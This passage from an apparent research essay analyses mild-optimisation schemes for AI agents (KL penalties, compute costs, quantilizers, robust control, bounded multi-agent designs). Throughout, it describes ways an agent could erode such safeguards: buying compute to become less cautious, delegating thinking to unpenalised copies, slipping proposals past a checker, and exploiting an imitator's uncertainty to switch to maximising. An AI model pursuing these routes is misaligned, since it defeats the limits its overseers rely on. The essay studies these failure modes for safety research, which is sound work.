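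The derivation above shows that an agent that pays to think gains from every increase in β unless its default can't be improved, whereas Armstrong's satisficer is indifferent among plans that reach its target. The agent doesn't need to rewrite its goals or its way of choosing, because the same rule that made it settle for a good option makes it search for the best one once thinking costs little enough. The derivation covers every utility function over the agent's actions, but it doesn't account for the possibility that acquiring compute could itself harm something the agent values.

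### Buying compute is also a departure from the default

An agent that rarely buys processors by default would have to pay the current price per nat for departing from that default to buy one. Its caution might therefore keep it from buying the processors that would make it less cautious.

The formula for the best policy shows how the agent's probability of taking more processing power rises with the number of decisions ahead. Suppose an agent at β = 1 has a single chance to move to β = 4 for free, and its default probability of doing so is 0.001. The upgrade is worth 0.39 for each later decision, so the agent multiplies its odds of taking it by exp(0.39N), where N is the number of later decisions. It takes the upgrade 0.15% of the time with one decision ahead, about 5% with 10, 73% with 20, and 99% with 30.

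The objection fails for long-lived agents because they incur the penalty for the purchase once and benefit every time they decide. Making the purchase certain takes 6.91 nats, a penalty of 6.91 units of utility at β = 1, which the agent recovers within 18 decisions.

If an agent can buy compute in small amounts, the first purchase is the hardest to reach, because later ones add more per decision and the penalty per nat falls as β rises. Moving from β = 1 to β = 2 adds 0.10 per decision, the next step adds 0.14 and the one after that adds 0.16. An agent that has reached β = 4 could commit itself to an equally unusual purchase for a penalty of only 1.73.

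The objection holds completely when the default gives the purchase zero probability, but a default learned by imitation is unlikely to. A developer who wants zero probability has to make the purchase impossible, for example by giving the agent no way to pay.

### Can an agent know what its thinking costs?

The agent may also have no way to calculate V(β), because weighing the cost of its own thinking leads to a regress. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem at each higher level of the regress is typically harder than the one below it, and conclude that no agent can fully grasp its own resources for deliberation.

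The proposed alternative, an interrupted agent, works like an "anytime" algorithm, which has an answer ready whenever it stops. The agent has no information about the size of its penalty, so only an outside observer could work out the 0.39 figure.

The argument rules out a perfect calculation, but an agent can want a faster machine without one. Ortega and colleagues say that agents may still reason about their own reasoning, and that the regress only prevents such reasoning from being a complete theory of limited rationality. A chess player knows she plays better with an hour on the clock than with five minutes, and she can prefer the hour without a theory of what each minute is worth. An agent could learn from a record of its own decisions that it also does better with more thinking.

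How much an agent with imperfect self-knowledge wants more compute depends on what it gets wrong about itself. If it wrongly expects to finish every search, it sees no benefit in more compute, because it thinks it will find the best action anyway. If it knows that it usually runs out of time but ignores the cost of thinking, it considers only expected utility, which rises from 0.24 at β = 1 to 1.22 at β = 4. That agent would give up as much as 0.98 in utility for an upgrade whose net value is 0.39. The regress makes the size of the incentive uncertain, and it can lead the agent to overestimate the value of an upgrade as easily as to underestimate it.

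The people who run an agent can also check whether it earns more on a larger machine, and they can buy that machine even if the agent has no notion of its own limits.

### Penalties that hardware does not lower

In language model training, the KL penalty is usually a term in the formula for the model's score, with a weight the developer chooses. Faster chips let the developer run more training in a day, but each nat away from the reference model still lowers the score by the same amount. The model cannot reduce the penalty per nat by acquiring hardware, so the calculation of V(β) gives it no reason to acquire more.

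This is the strongest of the objections, and for a penalty of this kind I see no way around it within the theory. But a model trained this way may still have a use for compute. The penalty no longer applies once training ends, and the developer may let the finished model generate many candidate answers or reason at length before acting. That later search uses real resources, and cheaper hardware lets the developer run more of it.

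An agent that can edit its own penalty could lower the number in the formula without reducing the resources that thinking takes. If it stays near its default to protect against error, it would refuse a higher β even if raising it took no extra resources.

### Charging an agent for thinking

Some training methods penalise computation directly. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* cites Alex Graves's adaptive computation time, in which a neural network that processes its input step by step also outputs a probability of continuing to compute. The training formula penalises the network for the time it takes. PonderNet and PALBERT are later systems that take a similar approach. The penalty depends on the number of computing steps, so a faster chip doesn't reduce it.

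The author hopes that this sort of penalty could keep an agent from exploiting flaws in the penalty itself, even if its designers specified it badly. An agent could score very well by delegating its thinking to a machine the penalty doesn't cover, and a maximiser would find and use that escape. But an agent penalised for searching takes the first plan that is good enough, and most such plans may not involve delegation. Suppose 0.1% of the plans the agent would pick by default involve delegating, and half of all plans are good enough. The agent then delegates once in 500 decisions. If only 1% of plans are good enough, it delegates once in ten. The protection therefore works only if the standard is low and there are plenty of harmless ways to meet it.

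Even one escape in 500 is a high rate for an agent that keeps working. To keep the chance of any escape at 1% over 1,000 decisions, the agent could delegate at most about once in 100,000 decisions. The author accepts that the scheme would need very rare escapes, a limited number of steps or some further safeguard.

A complete escape from the penalty on thinking brings back full maximising, but a partial escape is harder to notice. Each partial escape lowers the penalty a little, so the agent searches harder and is more likely to find the next gap in it. In the ticket example, halving the penalty makes the agent about 40% more likely to choose any given option at the very top. The change can also be abrupt. In the trap example, the agent that is penalised for each draw would show no change through several partial escapes before it fell into the trap.

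An agent could also avoid a penalty on its own thinking by building a copy of itself that has no penalty, as a reader of the post objected. Extending the penalty to every mind the agent helps to create is difficult, because the designer then has to decide whose thinking counts. The penalty should cover a program that the agent writes, but not all the thinking that people later do as a result of the agent's actions. Another reader suggested penalizing the use of negentropy, roughly the usable order that physical processes consume, instead of time or energy. This might cover delegated work as well, since every computer consumes negentropy, but human brains consume it too, so the designer would still have to decide whose thinking counts.

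A penalty on all computation would also favour plans that are quick to execute, because in a real system it is hard to separate the computation that chooses a plan from the computation that carries it out. A designer who wants a milder search therefore gets simpler plans too, and cannot adjust the two separately. One possible benefit is that an agent rewarded for solving puzzles may reach a point where the penalty for further checking exceeds the reward, and its best plan is then to switch itself off. But if the puzzles are too hard or the penalty is too high, its best plan is to give up at once.

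The scheme has an advantage over a satisficer or a quantilizer, which use a special rule for choosing and might do better by their own standards if they dropped it. An agent that pays to think has no such reason to change its rule, because it is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, with the cost of thinking included. But it gains from anything that lowers that cost, so it has a reason to lower it. The post's author does not expect a simple version to keep real agents mild, and describes the idea as a direction for research.

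### Bounds as part of the design

In a position paper from June 2026, Hyland and colleagues, including Pedro Ortega, take the idea of deliberate limits further. They propose that developers treat limits on compute, memory, information, authority and affordances as design choices as well as obstacles. An affordance is something the agent's situation allows it to do, such as sending an email. The limits can be hard, like a fixed budget for computation or a ban on outside communication, or soft, like a charge for computing or a penalty for side effects. For demanding tasks, the developer would combine many limited agents into what the paper calls a bounded multi-agent system.

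The argument for this design is that many kinds of harm require several abilities at once. An assistant that can read private mail, browse untrusted web pages and send messages can leak secrets if a web page contains a hidden instruction to do so. If the developer gives these abilities to three separate agents, the secret has to pass from one agent to another, and the developer can log, filter or block the transfer. What an agent is allowed to do then matters as much as how well it thinks, and a weak program with too many permissions may be more dangerous than a powerful planner with no authority to act.

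In the trading program, one component would search for trades, another would check each proposal for wider effects such as a market crash, and only a third could place orders. If the checker stopped nine out of ten extreme trades, the expected loss from them would fall tenfold, whatever the value of β. This protection doesn't wear off when the search component thinks harder, unless that component also learns to get its proposals past the checker. But if the checker used the search component's utility function, which leaves out the crash, it would stop none of these trades. Hyland and colleagues point out that, in general, redundancy helps only when the components make different mistakes.

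They also claim that limits reduce the damage from a badly specified goal, because a limited agent can carry out fewer policies and is less likely to reach the extreme ones where the error matters most. In support, they cite the mathematical equivalence between a KL penalty and a guard against an imaginary opponent. The equivalence is exact at a fixed β, but if β reflects a limit on compute, the guard weakens as the limit loosens. They acknowledge that limits can also cause harm, since an agent with little foresight may follow a disastrous plan on a long task.

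Using many limited agents means "reduced general capability per unit of compute", a loss that Hyland and colleagues consider well worth accepting. Agents that work together have to exchange messages, repeat work and wait for one another, and this overhead can exceed what specialisation saves. A single model does better when a task depends on keeping everything in one context or on a long chain of dependent steps. Some work, such as open-ended research, may not divide cleanly, and some useful abilities are also dangerous. Hyland and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the design to suit the task and do not claim that many limited agents are always better. Their paper presents an argument but no new experiments, and they call for benchmarks comparing the two designs on the same tasks and budgets.

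Limiting an agent's compute restricts what it can do, which gives developers a motive to loosen the limits. The paper observes that commercial incentives already favour a single product that covers many uses, and a developer would benefit from raising a component's compute budget for the same reason the agent would. A hard limit stops the agent from getting more compute only if someone else controls the budget and doesn't raise it.

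By delegating to one another, a group of limited agents may also assemble the full set of abilities that the design was meant to keep apart. The component that assigns the work could become a new all-powerful agent if it sees everything and can order anything. Proving that each component is safe does not, in general, prove that the whole system is safe. Hyland and colleagues list as an open problem whether a developer can restrict one ability, such as how far ahead an agent plans, without the agent using its other resources to compensate.

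## Why the robustness reading predicts lasting caution

On the robustness reading, the KL penalty protects the agent against an imaginary opponent who can lower the agent's utilities but is penalized for doing so. We can calculate the opponent's best move exactly, and from that the size of the errors the KL penalty protects against.

### The opponent's best move

The agent moves first and commits to a policy p. The opponent then subtracts an amount Δ(x) from the utility of each action, where a negative Δ(x) adds to the utility instead. For these changes it pays the agent

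(1/β) [Σ p0(x) exp(βΔ(x)) − 1]

The price grows exponentially with the size of a cut, and the same cut is cheaper if the action is rare under the default. The opponent wants to leave the agent with as little as possible, counting the payment. If it cuts the utility of action x slightly further, the agent loses p(x) per unit of the cut and gains p0(x) exp(βΔ(x)) in extra payment. The opponent therefore keeps cutting until the two are equal, which happens at

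Δ*(x) = (1/β) ln[p(x)/p0(x)]

At that point each term p0(x) exp(βΔ*(x)) equals p(x), so the terms sum to 1 and the payment is zero. The agent's only loss is the average cut, Σ p(x)Δ*(x), which equals the KL penalty, (1/β) KL(p‖p0). An agent that maximises expected utility minus the penalty therefore chooses the policy that does best against this opponent. The original game in Ortega and Lee has a slightly different price, which shifts every cut by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged.

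In the trap example at β = 1, the opponent makes these changes:

| Action | Probability at β = 1 | Apparent utility | Opponent's change | Utility left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5% | 0 | +0.16 | 0.16 |
| Good | 22.9% | 1 | −0.84 | 0.16 |
| Extreme | 0.6% | 2 | −1.84 | 0.16 |

The changes lower the agent's expected utility by 0.08, which is the KL penalty at β = 1. All three actions end up worth 0.16, the agent's net value, so it can't do better by switching between them. Ortega and Lee prove that the opponent's best move always makes the utilities equal. If one action still had a higher utility than the others, the agent would take it more often, and the opponent would then gain by lowering that utility further.

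The agent protects itself by spreading its choices across actions. If it always took the extreme action, the opponent would cut that action's utility by 6.91, leaving the agent with a utility of −4.91.

Brekelmans and colleagues convert the penalty on thinking into a limit on how an opponent can change the agent's utilities. The opponent may make any changes for which Σ p0(x) exp(βΔ(x)) is at most 1, where Δ(x) is the cut to action x's utility, and the agent still earns at least its net value. Under this rule the opponent can't lower one utility without raising another. The cut to any single action must also stay below (1/β) ln(1/p0(x)). At β = 1 that limit is 0.11 for the ordinary action, 2.31 for the good one and 6.91 for the extreme one, which equals the penalty in nats for always choosing that action. The agent therefore allows for larger errors about actions it rarely takes, which is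 sensible if it learned its utilities from ordinary experience.

### A grid with water in it

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the result with a small simulated grid. The agent earns 5 for picking up a pill, loses 1 for stepping into water and gets nothing otherwise. They trained it with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, at several penalty strengths. Its default was to move in each of the four directions with equal probability. On the square just left of the goal, where the obvious move is right, the opponent cuts the reward for moving right and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water.

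A strong penalty lets the agent withstand a strong opponent but lowers its net value. With a weak penalty, the agent behaves almost like a maximiser and can withstand only a weak opponent. The paper also confirms that the opponent's changes left the agent indifferent between its moves. These results demonstrate the mathematics but don't test the prediction about compute, because β was set by hand. The agent's default is to move at random, which sometimes takes it into the water. A stronger penalty therefore protects it against errors in its rewards, but makes it enter the water more often if the rewards are right.

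An earlier analysis reached the surprising conclusion that a stronger penalty could make an agent less robust. It used an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness without reference to a default. With a uniform default, the bonus and the KL penalty produce the same policy because they differ only by a constant. But Brekelmans and colleagues show that this constant changes which errors the robustness guarantee covers. With the entropy bonus, the guarantee covers only rewards that turn out higher than expected, which is of little use. When the penalty includes the default, the guarantee also covers rewards that turn out lower than expected, and a stronger penalty then gives more protection.

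### Distrust of a model

Economists arrived at a similar formula by thinking about people who use a model of the world without fully trusting it. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced what they call multiplier preferences in 2001. Suppose an option gives utility u(s) if the world turns out to be in state s, and the person's best model gives each state a probability m0(s). The person values the option at

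min over m of [Σ m(s)u(s) + θ KL(m‖m0)]

The person looks for the alternative model m that makes the option worst, but a model counts for less the further it is from their own model, m0. The option's value is then −θ ln Σ m0(s) exp(−u(s)/θ), which has the same form as the net value, with −1/θ in place of β. A large θ means the person trusts their model, and as θ goes to infinity they simply maximise expected utility.

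Suppose the trading program's model does include the crash, and gives the extreme trade a 99% chance of earning 2 and a 1% chance of losing 50. The trade has an expected utility of 1.48. At θ = 50, the program values the trade using its worst-case model, which puts the chance of a crash at 2.8%. Including the penalty on that model, the trade is worth 1.09, so the program still makes it. At θ = 10, the worst-case chance of a crash is 65% and the trade is worth −8.3, so the program does nothing, even on a faster computer that calculates this value sooner.

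The KL term here compares models, not policies, so someone with multiplier preferences has no default behaviour to stay near. The meaning of the parameter carries over to the KL-penalised agent, and so does a weakness. If the program's model gives the crash zero probability, every model that includes a crash is infinitely far away, and the program ignores the possibility at any θ.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) gives axioms for these preferences and links θ to observable choices, so economists can measure this kind of distrust from data. They need more than one kind of gamble to do so. Within one kind, the formula ranks gambles exactly as an expected-utility maximiser with the utility function −exp(−u/θ) would, so a person who distrusts the model and a person who simply dislikes risk would make the same choices. To separate them, an observer could compare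 bets on a fair coin with bets whose odds come only from the model, since a person who distrusts the model has no reason to distrust the coin.

It is less clear whether θ stays the same when the task changes. Economists routinely measure a person's risk aversion in one setting and use the number in another. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, argue that carrying the number over mechanically is unappealing for some kinds of aversion to misspecification, and that existing axioms give little guidance on how to do it. An agent moved from trading shares to running a power station might therefore become more or less cautious on the same hardware, so the robustness reading predicts lasting caution only as long as the possible errors stay the same.

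### Why the agent refuses the upgrade

The opponent's budget doesn't depend on processor speed, so a robust agent has no reason to raise its β when thinking takes less effort. Suppose two agents have β = 1, one to save effort and the other, the robust agent, to guard against error. Both are offered a machine that cuts the effort of thinking to a quarter. The effort-saving agent would give up as much as 0.39 units of utility per decision for the machine, and would then adopt the β = 4 policy.

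The second agent judges the β = 4 policy by its own penalty of 1 per nat. The policy's apparent expected utility is 1.224 and its divergence from the default is 2.668 nats, so it scores −1.444, compared with 0.163 for the agent's current policy. The score is so low because the opponent would respond to the β = 4 policy by cutting the utility of the extreme action to −3.77 and of the good action to −0.77. It would raise the ordinary action's utility to 2.23, but the policy takes that action only 10% of the time. Moving to β = 4 would lower the robust agent's score by 1.61 per decision, so it refuses even if the change is free.

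The robust agent can accept the faster machine without changing its policy. If the agent has been too slow to work out its best policy and has been following its default, the machine could raise its net value from 0.10 to 0.16 and move its policy 0.08 nats away from that default. Once the agent has found its best policy, more processing power doesn't help it unless it uses that power to learn where its utilities are wrong.

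Many agents would presumably have both motives. If thinking carries a penalty of 0.5 per nat and distrust adds another 0.5, the total is 1, and the agent behaves as it does at β = 1. When the thinking penalty disappears, the total falls to 0.5. The agent's chance of taking the extreme action then rises from 0.6% to 3.2%, but no further, however good the hardware gets. Without the distrust, it would rise towards 100%. So an agent that becomes less cautious when it first gains compute may still keep some of its caution.

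### A limit that ignores how good an action looks

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer gives a stronger guarantee against a hidden harm. Because it draws only from the top fraction q of its default, it takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the default does. Write h(x) for the harm that action x does, which is zero or more. Then

Σ Q(x)h(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ p0(x)h(x)

where Q is the quantilizer's policy. The proof needs only the limit on each action's probability. It makes no assumption about how the agent ranks the actions, so the limit holds for a clever quantilizer as well as a stupid one, and even for one whose utility function favours the most harmful actions.

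In the trap example the harm is 50 if the agent takes the extreme action and zero otherwise.

| Policy | Good action | Extreme action | Expected harm | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 23% | 0.6% | 0.31 | −0.09 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 99% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The quantilizer does ten times as much harm as the default, the most its guarantee allows, but still does much better overall because it almost always takes the good action. The example somewhat favors the quantilizer, since the good and extreme actions happen to make up exactly the top tenth. At q = 0.05, its true expected utility is already slightly negative.

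The KL-penalised agent does less harm than the quantilizer in this table, but only because the extreme action looks just modestly attractive. If that action appeared to be worth 10 instead of 2, the KL-penalised agent would take it 95% of the time at β = 1. The quantilizer would still take it 1% of the time, because it uses utilities only to rank actions and ignores how far apart they are. I think this makes the quantilizer the better design when the goal might be badly wrong, provided the default is trustworthy.

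Who sets q also matters. In the slot-machine example, the price of a ticket determined q, so cheaper tickets loosened the limit on harm. If a designer fixes q at 0.1 instead, the limit no longer depends on the ticket price, and extra compute helps the agent rank its options more accurately within the same limit.

The guarantee requires a search of about 1/q draws per decision. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, doubts that developers would find this worthwhile when they could train a larger model instead. He adds that a developer who wants more impressive results has to lower q, which weakens the guarantee and brings in stranger parts of the default. For example, a model trained on human writing might, if sampled often enough, produce the plans of a deceptive AI posing as a good biologist. A commenter on his post thought an unsafe default was a more important danger than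 the statistical trade-off between safety and filtering.

The guarantee also applies to each decision separately. If harms add up, the total over many decisions stays within the same multiple. But if the market crashes only after a particular sequence of six trades, six separate choices at q = 0.1 could make that sequence a million times as likely as it is under the default. Applying the cut-off once to whole sequences of trades would restore the tenfold limit but make the agent weaker.

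### Where the quantilizer's guarantee fails

A limit on harm differs from a limit on how badly the agent does overall. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) splits true performance into the reward the agent can see and a hidden part that it can't. He assumes that the hidden part lowers the default's true performance by at most k on average. If the hidden part is never positive, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its visible reward minus k/q, and no other policy has a better guarantee. In the trap example, the quantilizer's visible reward is 1.01. The extreme action has a visible reward of 2 but a true performance of −50, a gap of 52, so k is 0.052. The guarantee is therefore 1.01 − 0.52 = 0.49, which is exactly the quantilizer's true performance.

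The guarantee weakens if actions can also have hidden benefits. A skilled person might take some actions with large hidden harms and others with large hidden benefits, and so do fairly well on average. A quantilizer could keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. If an action can have a hidden benefit of up to c, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, or 9c at q = 0.1. If hidden benefits have no limit, there is no guarantee, and only exact imitation of the default is safe by this standard.

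Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the visible reward matched the real one poorly. In one, a car stuck between two hills earned visible reward for being far to the right, while the real aim was to reach the finish quickly. In another, a hopping robot earned visible reward for leaning forward, and an agent that maximised that reward fell over. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer was assumed not to want. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate the best-scoring human attempts, and compared them with an agent that imitated all the attempts and one that maximised the visible reward.

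The quantilizers beat the maximisers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and the pinball game. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, because the hidden part could only lower the score. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is more than the results support. He points out that his quantilizers only approximated the ideal, since they learned from a limited sample of attempts. He didn't vary the agents' compute, so the evidence that a quantilizer's caution lasts still comes from the proof. The entry *Quantilization* on LessWrong, a forum where researchers have discussed the idea since 2015, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than something one could build in practice.

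### What the hedge covers

Ortega (2026), in *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization*, proves that for a KL-penalised agent, the cost of information and the premium for insurance against error are the same quantity. The KL penalty is the premium, and the net value is what the agent is guaranteed to keep if its errors stay within the opponent's budget. Ortega calls this guaranteed amount a certificate.

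| β | Premium | Limit on a cut to the extreme action | Certified value | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 6.91 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.73 | 0.56 | −15.5 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.31 | −49.8 |

An agent at a higher β gives up more to guard against errors, because it has moved further from its default and has more at stake, yet the errors it can absorb are smaller. Ortega summarises this as "Thinking amplifies distortions". Deliberation moves an agent towards actions that look better, and so also towards the errors in how good they look.

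The certificate applies only to errors within the budget. Ortega warns that the loss from errors outside it could be arbitrarily bad. The trap's hidden gap of 52 is far beyond the limit of 6.91 at β = 1, and the agent's true expected utility of −0.09 is below the certified value of 0.16. The certified value still holds for an error outside the budget if the average error under the agent's policy is no larger than the premium. By that test, it would hold for the β = 1 agent with a hidden gap of up to about 12.5 on the extreme action, because the agent takes that action so rarely.

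The hedge wouldn't cover this trap at a lower β either. Even the default policy has an apparent value of 0.101 and a true value of 0.049. As β rises from zero, the certified value rises and the true value falls, so the certificate is wrong at every β. A robust agent at β = 1 still loses far less than one at β = 4. Its caution lasts, but it can be too weak for the error the agent actually faces.

An outsider can measure the certificate without seeing inside the agent. Ortega's method multiplies all the agent's losses by a number t between 0 and 1, records how well the agent does on the original losses, and averages the results over all values of t. For the agent at β = 1, this means averaging its apparent expected utility over every β from 0 to 1, which gives 0.16. In simulations, Ortega used this method to recover the certificates of three artificial decision-makers, each of which used a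 different measure of distance from the default.

Such a measurement shows how large the hedge is but not why it is that size. Ortega insists that no value of β is the right one and that different values express different attitudes to hedging. He also allows for several ways of changing β, including training time and the optimisation budget. In one example, he trained a small neural network on a regression task for different lengths of time. More training raised β, so this learner's hedge wears off as compute gets cheaper. In another, he used kernel ridge regression, a statistical method in which the analyst sets a number that limits how closely the curve fits the data, and varied that number. A faster computer would fit the same curve sooner but leave the hedge unchanged.

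## When robust caution weakens too

Evidence can make a robust agent distrust its model less, which weakens its caution. Even when the penalty stays fixed, it misses some errors, and a more capable agent is more likely to find them.

### Rival models that the data cannot yet rule out

An agent that guarded against every possible error would never act, so something has to limit the errors it considers. In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent (2010) use a statistical test to decide how much robustness is plausible. The agent guards only against rival models that it cannot reliably tell apart from its own using its data.

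QuantEcon's online lecture *Doubts or Variability?* explains the test. An analyst has T observations and must decide whether the agent's model or a rival model produced them. The detection-error probability is the average of two error rates, one for picking the rival when the agent's model is true and one for picking the agent's model when the rival is true. At 50%, the data don't help the analyst tell the models apart. Near zero, the data would almost certainly have shown that the rival was true if it were, so the agent has little reason to worry about it.

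Suppose the trading program is considering an ordinary trade. Its model says that the profit varies normally around 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1, and a rival model puts the average lower by w. The test picks whichever model has its average closer to the sample average. The sample average has a standard deviation of 1/√T, so the test goes wrong when chance moves it by more than w/2 towards the other model. The detection-error probability is therefore

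Φ(−w√T/2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Setting this to 10% gives w = 2.563/√T.

| Observations | Largest admissible gap | Worst-case average profit | KL per observation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.256 | −0.156 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 0.081 | 0.019 | 0.0033 |
| 10,000 | 0.0256 | 0.074 | 0.00033 |

A program that judges the trade by its worst case refuses it after 100 observations and accepts it after 1,000. Its best estimate is still 0.1 and its standard is still 10%, but it is less cautious because it has more data.

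The total KL divergence between the two models over all the observations is about 3.3 nats in every row. In the multiplier formula, the worst-case gap is inversely proportional to θ, which measures trust in the model, so θ must rise tenfold to keep the error rate at 10% when the data grow a hundredfold. An agent with a fixed θ would not make this adjustment, and the analyst chose the 10% rate.

The test also bears on Hansen and Miao's worry about carrying a measure of distrust from one setting to another. QuantEcon compares two models of US consumption over 235 quarters. A shock's effect lasts forever in one model and fades in the other. The same θ gives very different detection-error probabilities in the two models, so it is more natural to carry over the probability and let θ vary.

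### When doubt survives the evidence

Whether more data remove an agent's doubt depends on what stays the same between observations. If the agent repeatedly draws a ball from one urn and puts it back, it eventually learns the mix from the proportions it sees. The economist Massimo Marinacci showed in 2002 that ambiguity fades in this case. But if the contents of the urn keep changing in ways the agent cannot model, it can learn little about the next draw from past ones.

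Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, allow an agent's confidence to change along with its beliefs. The agent can learn the constant features of its environment, but however much it observes, it cannot learn the ones that vary for reasons it cannot theorise about, so its caution settles at a lasting level. Until then, growing confidence can change its behaviour considerably. In their application to investors, it produces a trend towards more stock market participation and investment, even where ordinary Bayesian learning does not.

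An agent may also doubt whether any of its models is right. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes this fear of misspecification from ambiguity, which is doubt about which model in a set is true. Data can identify the best model in the set without showing that it is good enough.

*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) studies an agent that fears its models are wrong, and fears this less when they explain the past well and more when they don't. If one of the models is right, the fear disappears in the long run and the agent maximises expected utility. If all of them are wrong, the result depends on how strictly the agent judges their failures. A lenient agent attributes too much of the failure to chance and loses its caution anyway. An overly demanding agent ends up planning for the worst case. A statistically sophisticated agent keeps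 an intermediate level of caution that reflects how badly its best models fit.

Lanzani proves that only the sophisticated agent meets two reasonable standards: it secures the payoff it could guarantee itself even if its models are wrong, and it has no long-run regret if one of them is right. Hansen and Sargent's original formula, which fixes the level of distrust, does not meet both. This is a good argument for letting evidence reduce caution.

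Weakening caution is dangerous because an agent may learn little about bold actions from the results of cautious ones. In Lanzani's example, a central bank follows a conservative policy that its models explain well, so it worries less that the models are wrong and tries a more aggressive policy. The models explain the results of that policy badly, and the bank goes back to the conservative one. A trading program could go through the same cycle. Years of ordinary trades would make its model look reliable, and it would return to caution only after losing 50 on the extreme trade.

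In other cases, the error is never corrected. *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001) describes an equilibrium in which even infinite samples would not reveal the misspecification. An agent in that position could remain cautious forever if it distrusted its model to begin with, or remain confidently wrong if it did not.

### More processing from the same data

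The test depends on the number of observations, but a slow agent may not be able to use all the ones it has. If the trading program holds 10,000 records and has time to analyse only 100, its admissible gap is 0.256. On a machine a hundred times as fast, it can analyse all 10,000, and the gap falls to 0.0256. After that, more processing power doesn't narrow the gap.

Up to that point, a robust agent whose distrust adjusts to the evidence behaves much like an agent that is saving effort, because both become less cautious as they gain compute. This complicates the experiment for telling the two explanations apart, since extra compute may reduce the agent's uncertainty even if its data stay the same.

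Such an agent also has a reason to want better hardware. After 100 observations it declines the trade and earns nothing, but after 10,000 it can count on at least 0.074 per trade by its own standard. The incentive is limited because even complete certainty would be worth only 0.1 per trade. A capable agent may gain more by running its own experiments, which produce data that a weaker agent would never have.

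### A wrong goal may leave no trace

The errors so far have been about the world, but the trading program's error is in its utility function, which leaves out the crash. Suppose the program predicts the crash perfectly but gives it no weight. The true utility of the extreme trade is 2 under one hypothesis and −50 under another. Both hypotheses predict the same prices, crash and recorded utility of 2. No observation favours either one, so the detection-error probability stays at 50% however much data the program collects.

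An agent that counts the second hypothesis as a possibility would therefore stay cautious indefinitely. But an agent that treats its stated utility as the definition of its goal considers no alternative, and nothing it observes would prompt it to add one. It could become certain about the world, drop its caution and take the extreme trade. It could detect the error only if some of its data bore on the true goal. For example, the program's owner might object to trades that cause crashes, and the program might treat the objection as evidence about what its goal should be.

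The KL penalty does not make this distinction. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion models, points out that when two outputs are equally likely under the default, the trained model's preference between them depends only on the proxy reward. If a harmful trade and a sound trade had the same default probability and the harmful one's proxy reward was higher by 1, an agent would take the harmful trade 2.7 times as often as the sound one at β = 1, and 55 times as often at β = 4.

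### A default that keeps simple extremes possible

The penalty can fail even if it never changes, because an agent can exploit an imitator's uncertainty about the person it copies. Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem is worst in situations that are new to the imitator, and that more training data barely helps.

Their imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor. It gives a weight to every computable rule that might describe the person's behaviour, starting at 2⁻ⁿ for a rule that takes n bits to write down, and lowers the weight of rules that predict badly. Any rule that has predicted well can be changed so that the person behaves as before until some unprecedented event, and from then on does whatever gives the agent nearly the highest possible utility. The changed rule has made the same predictions so far, so past data can't favour the original over it. If the change takes Δ extra bits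 to write down, the changed rule keeps at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight.

An agent that waits for the event and then switches to maximising is therefore at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, from its default over the rest of its life. The change takes few bits to describe if the event and the utility function are simple. If it takes 100 bits, the agent's penalty is at most 69 nats, however extreme its later behaviour is. At β = 1, a switch that gains 1 unit of utility per decision outweighs that penalty within 70 decisions.

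The amount of training data affects this limit only indirectly. With more data, the simplest events are more likely to have happened already, and the remaining ones take more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

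The proof relies on an imitator that no one can build, and its conclusion is alarming only if the highest-utility policies are harmful. The failure also requires an agent capable enough to find those policies, so greater capability makes it worse. A longer working life does too, because the agent has more time to make up for the one-off penalty. A better imitator doesn't fix the failure, because a careful and open-minded predictor doesn't rule things out.

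To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of the language model Mixtral. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the agent's reward depended on how positive the student sounded. The agent's divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, but with 10 it managed this only part of the time. A silent student scored as neutral, so mutual silence earned a steady reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, and continuing the silence added little.

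A budget of 10 nats is enough to raise an event's probability from 1 in 22,000 to certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would repeatedly answer with silence in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent's behavior probably differed more from that of real teachers than from that of the model imitating them. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, rated the original model's transcripts above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same budget, silence was at least as frequent. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can use a small budget to push an imitator into a simple, repetitive pattern. It did not test the claim about unprecedented events, and the silence it produced is far from a catastrophe.

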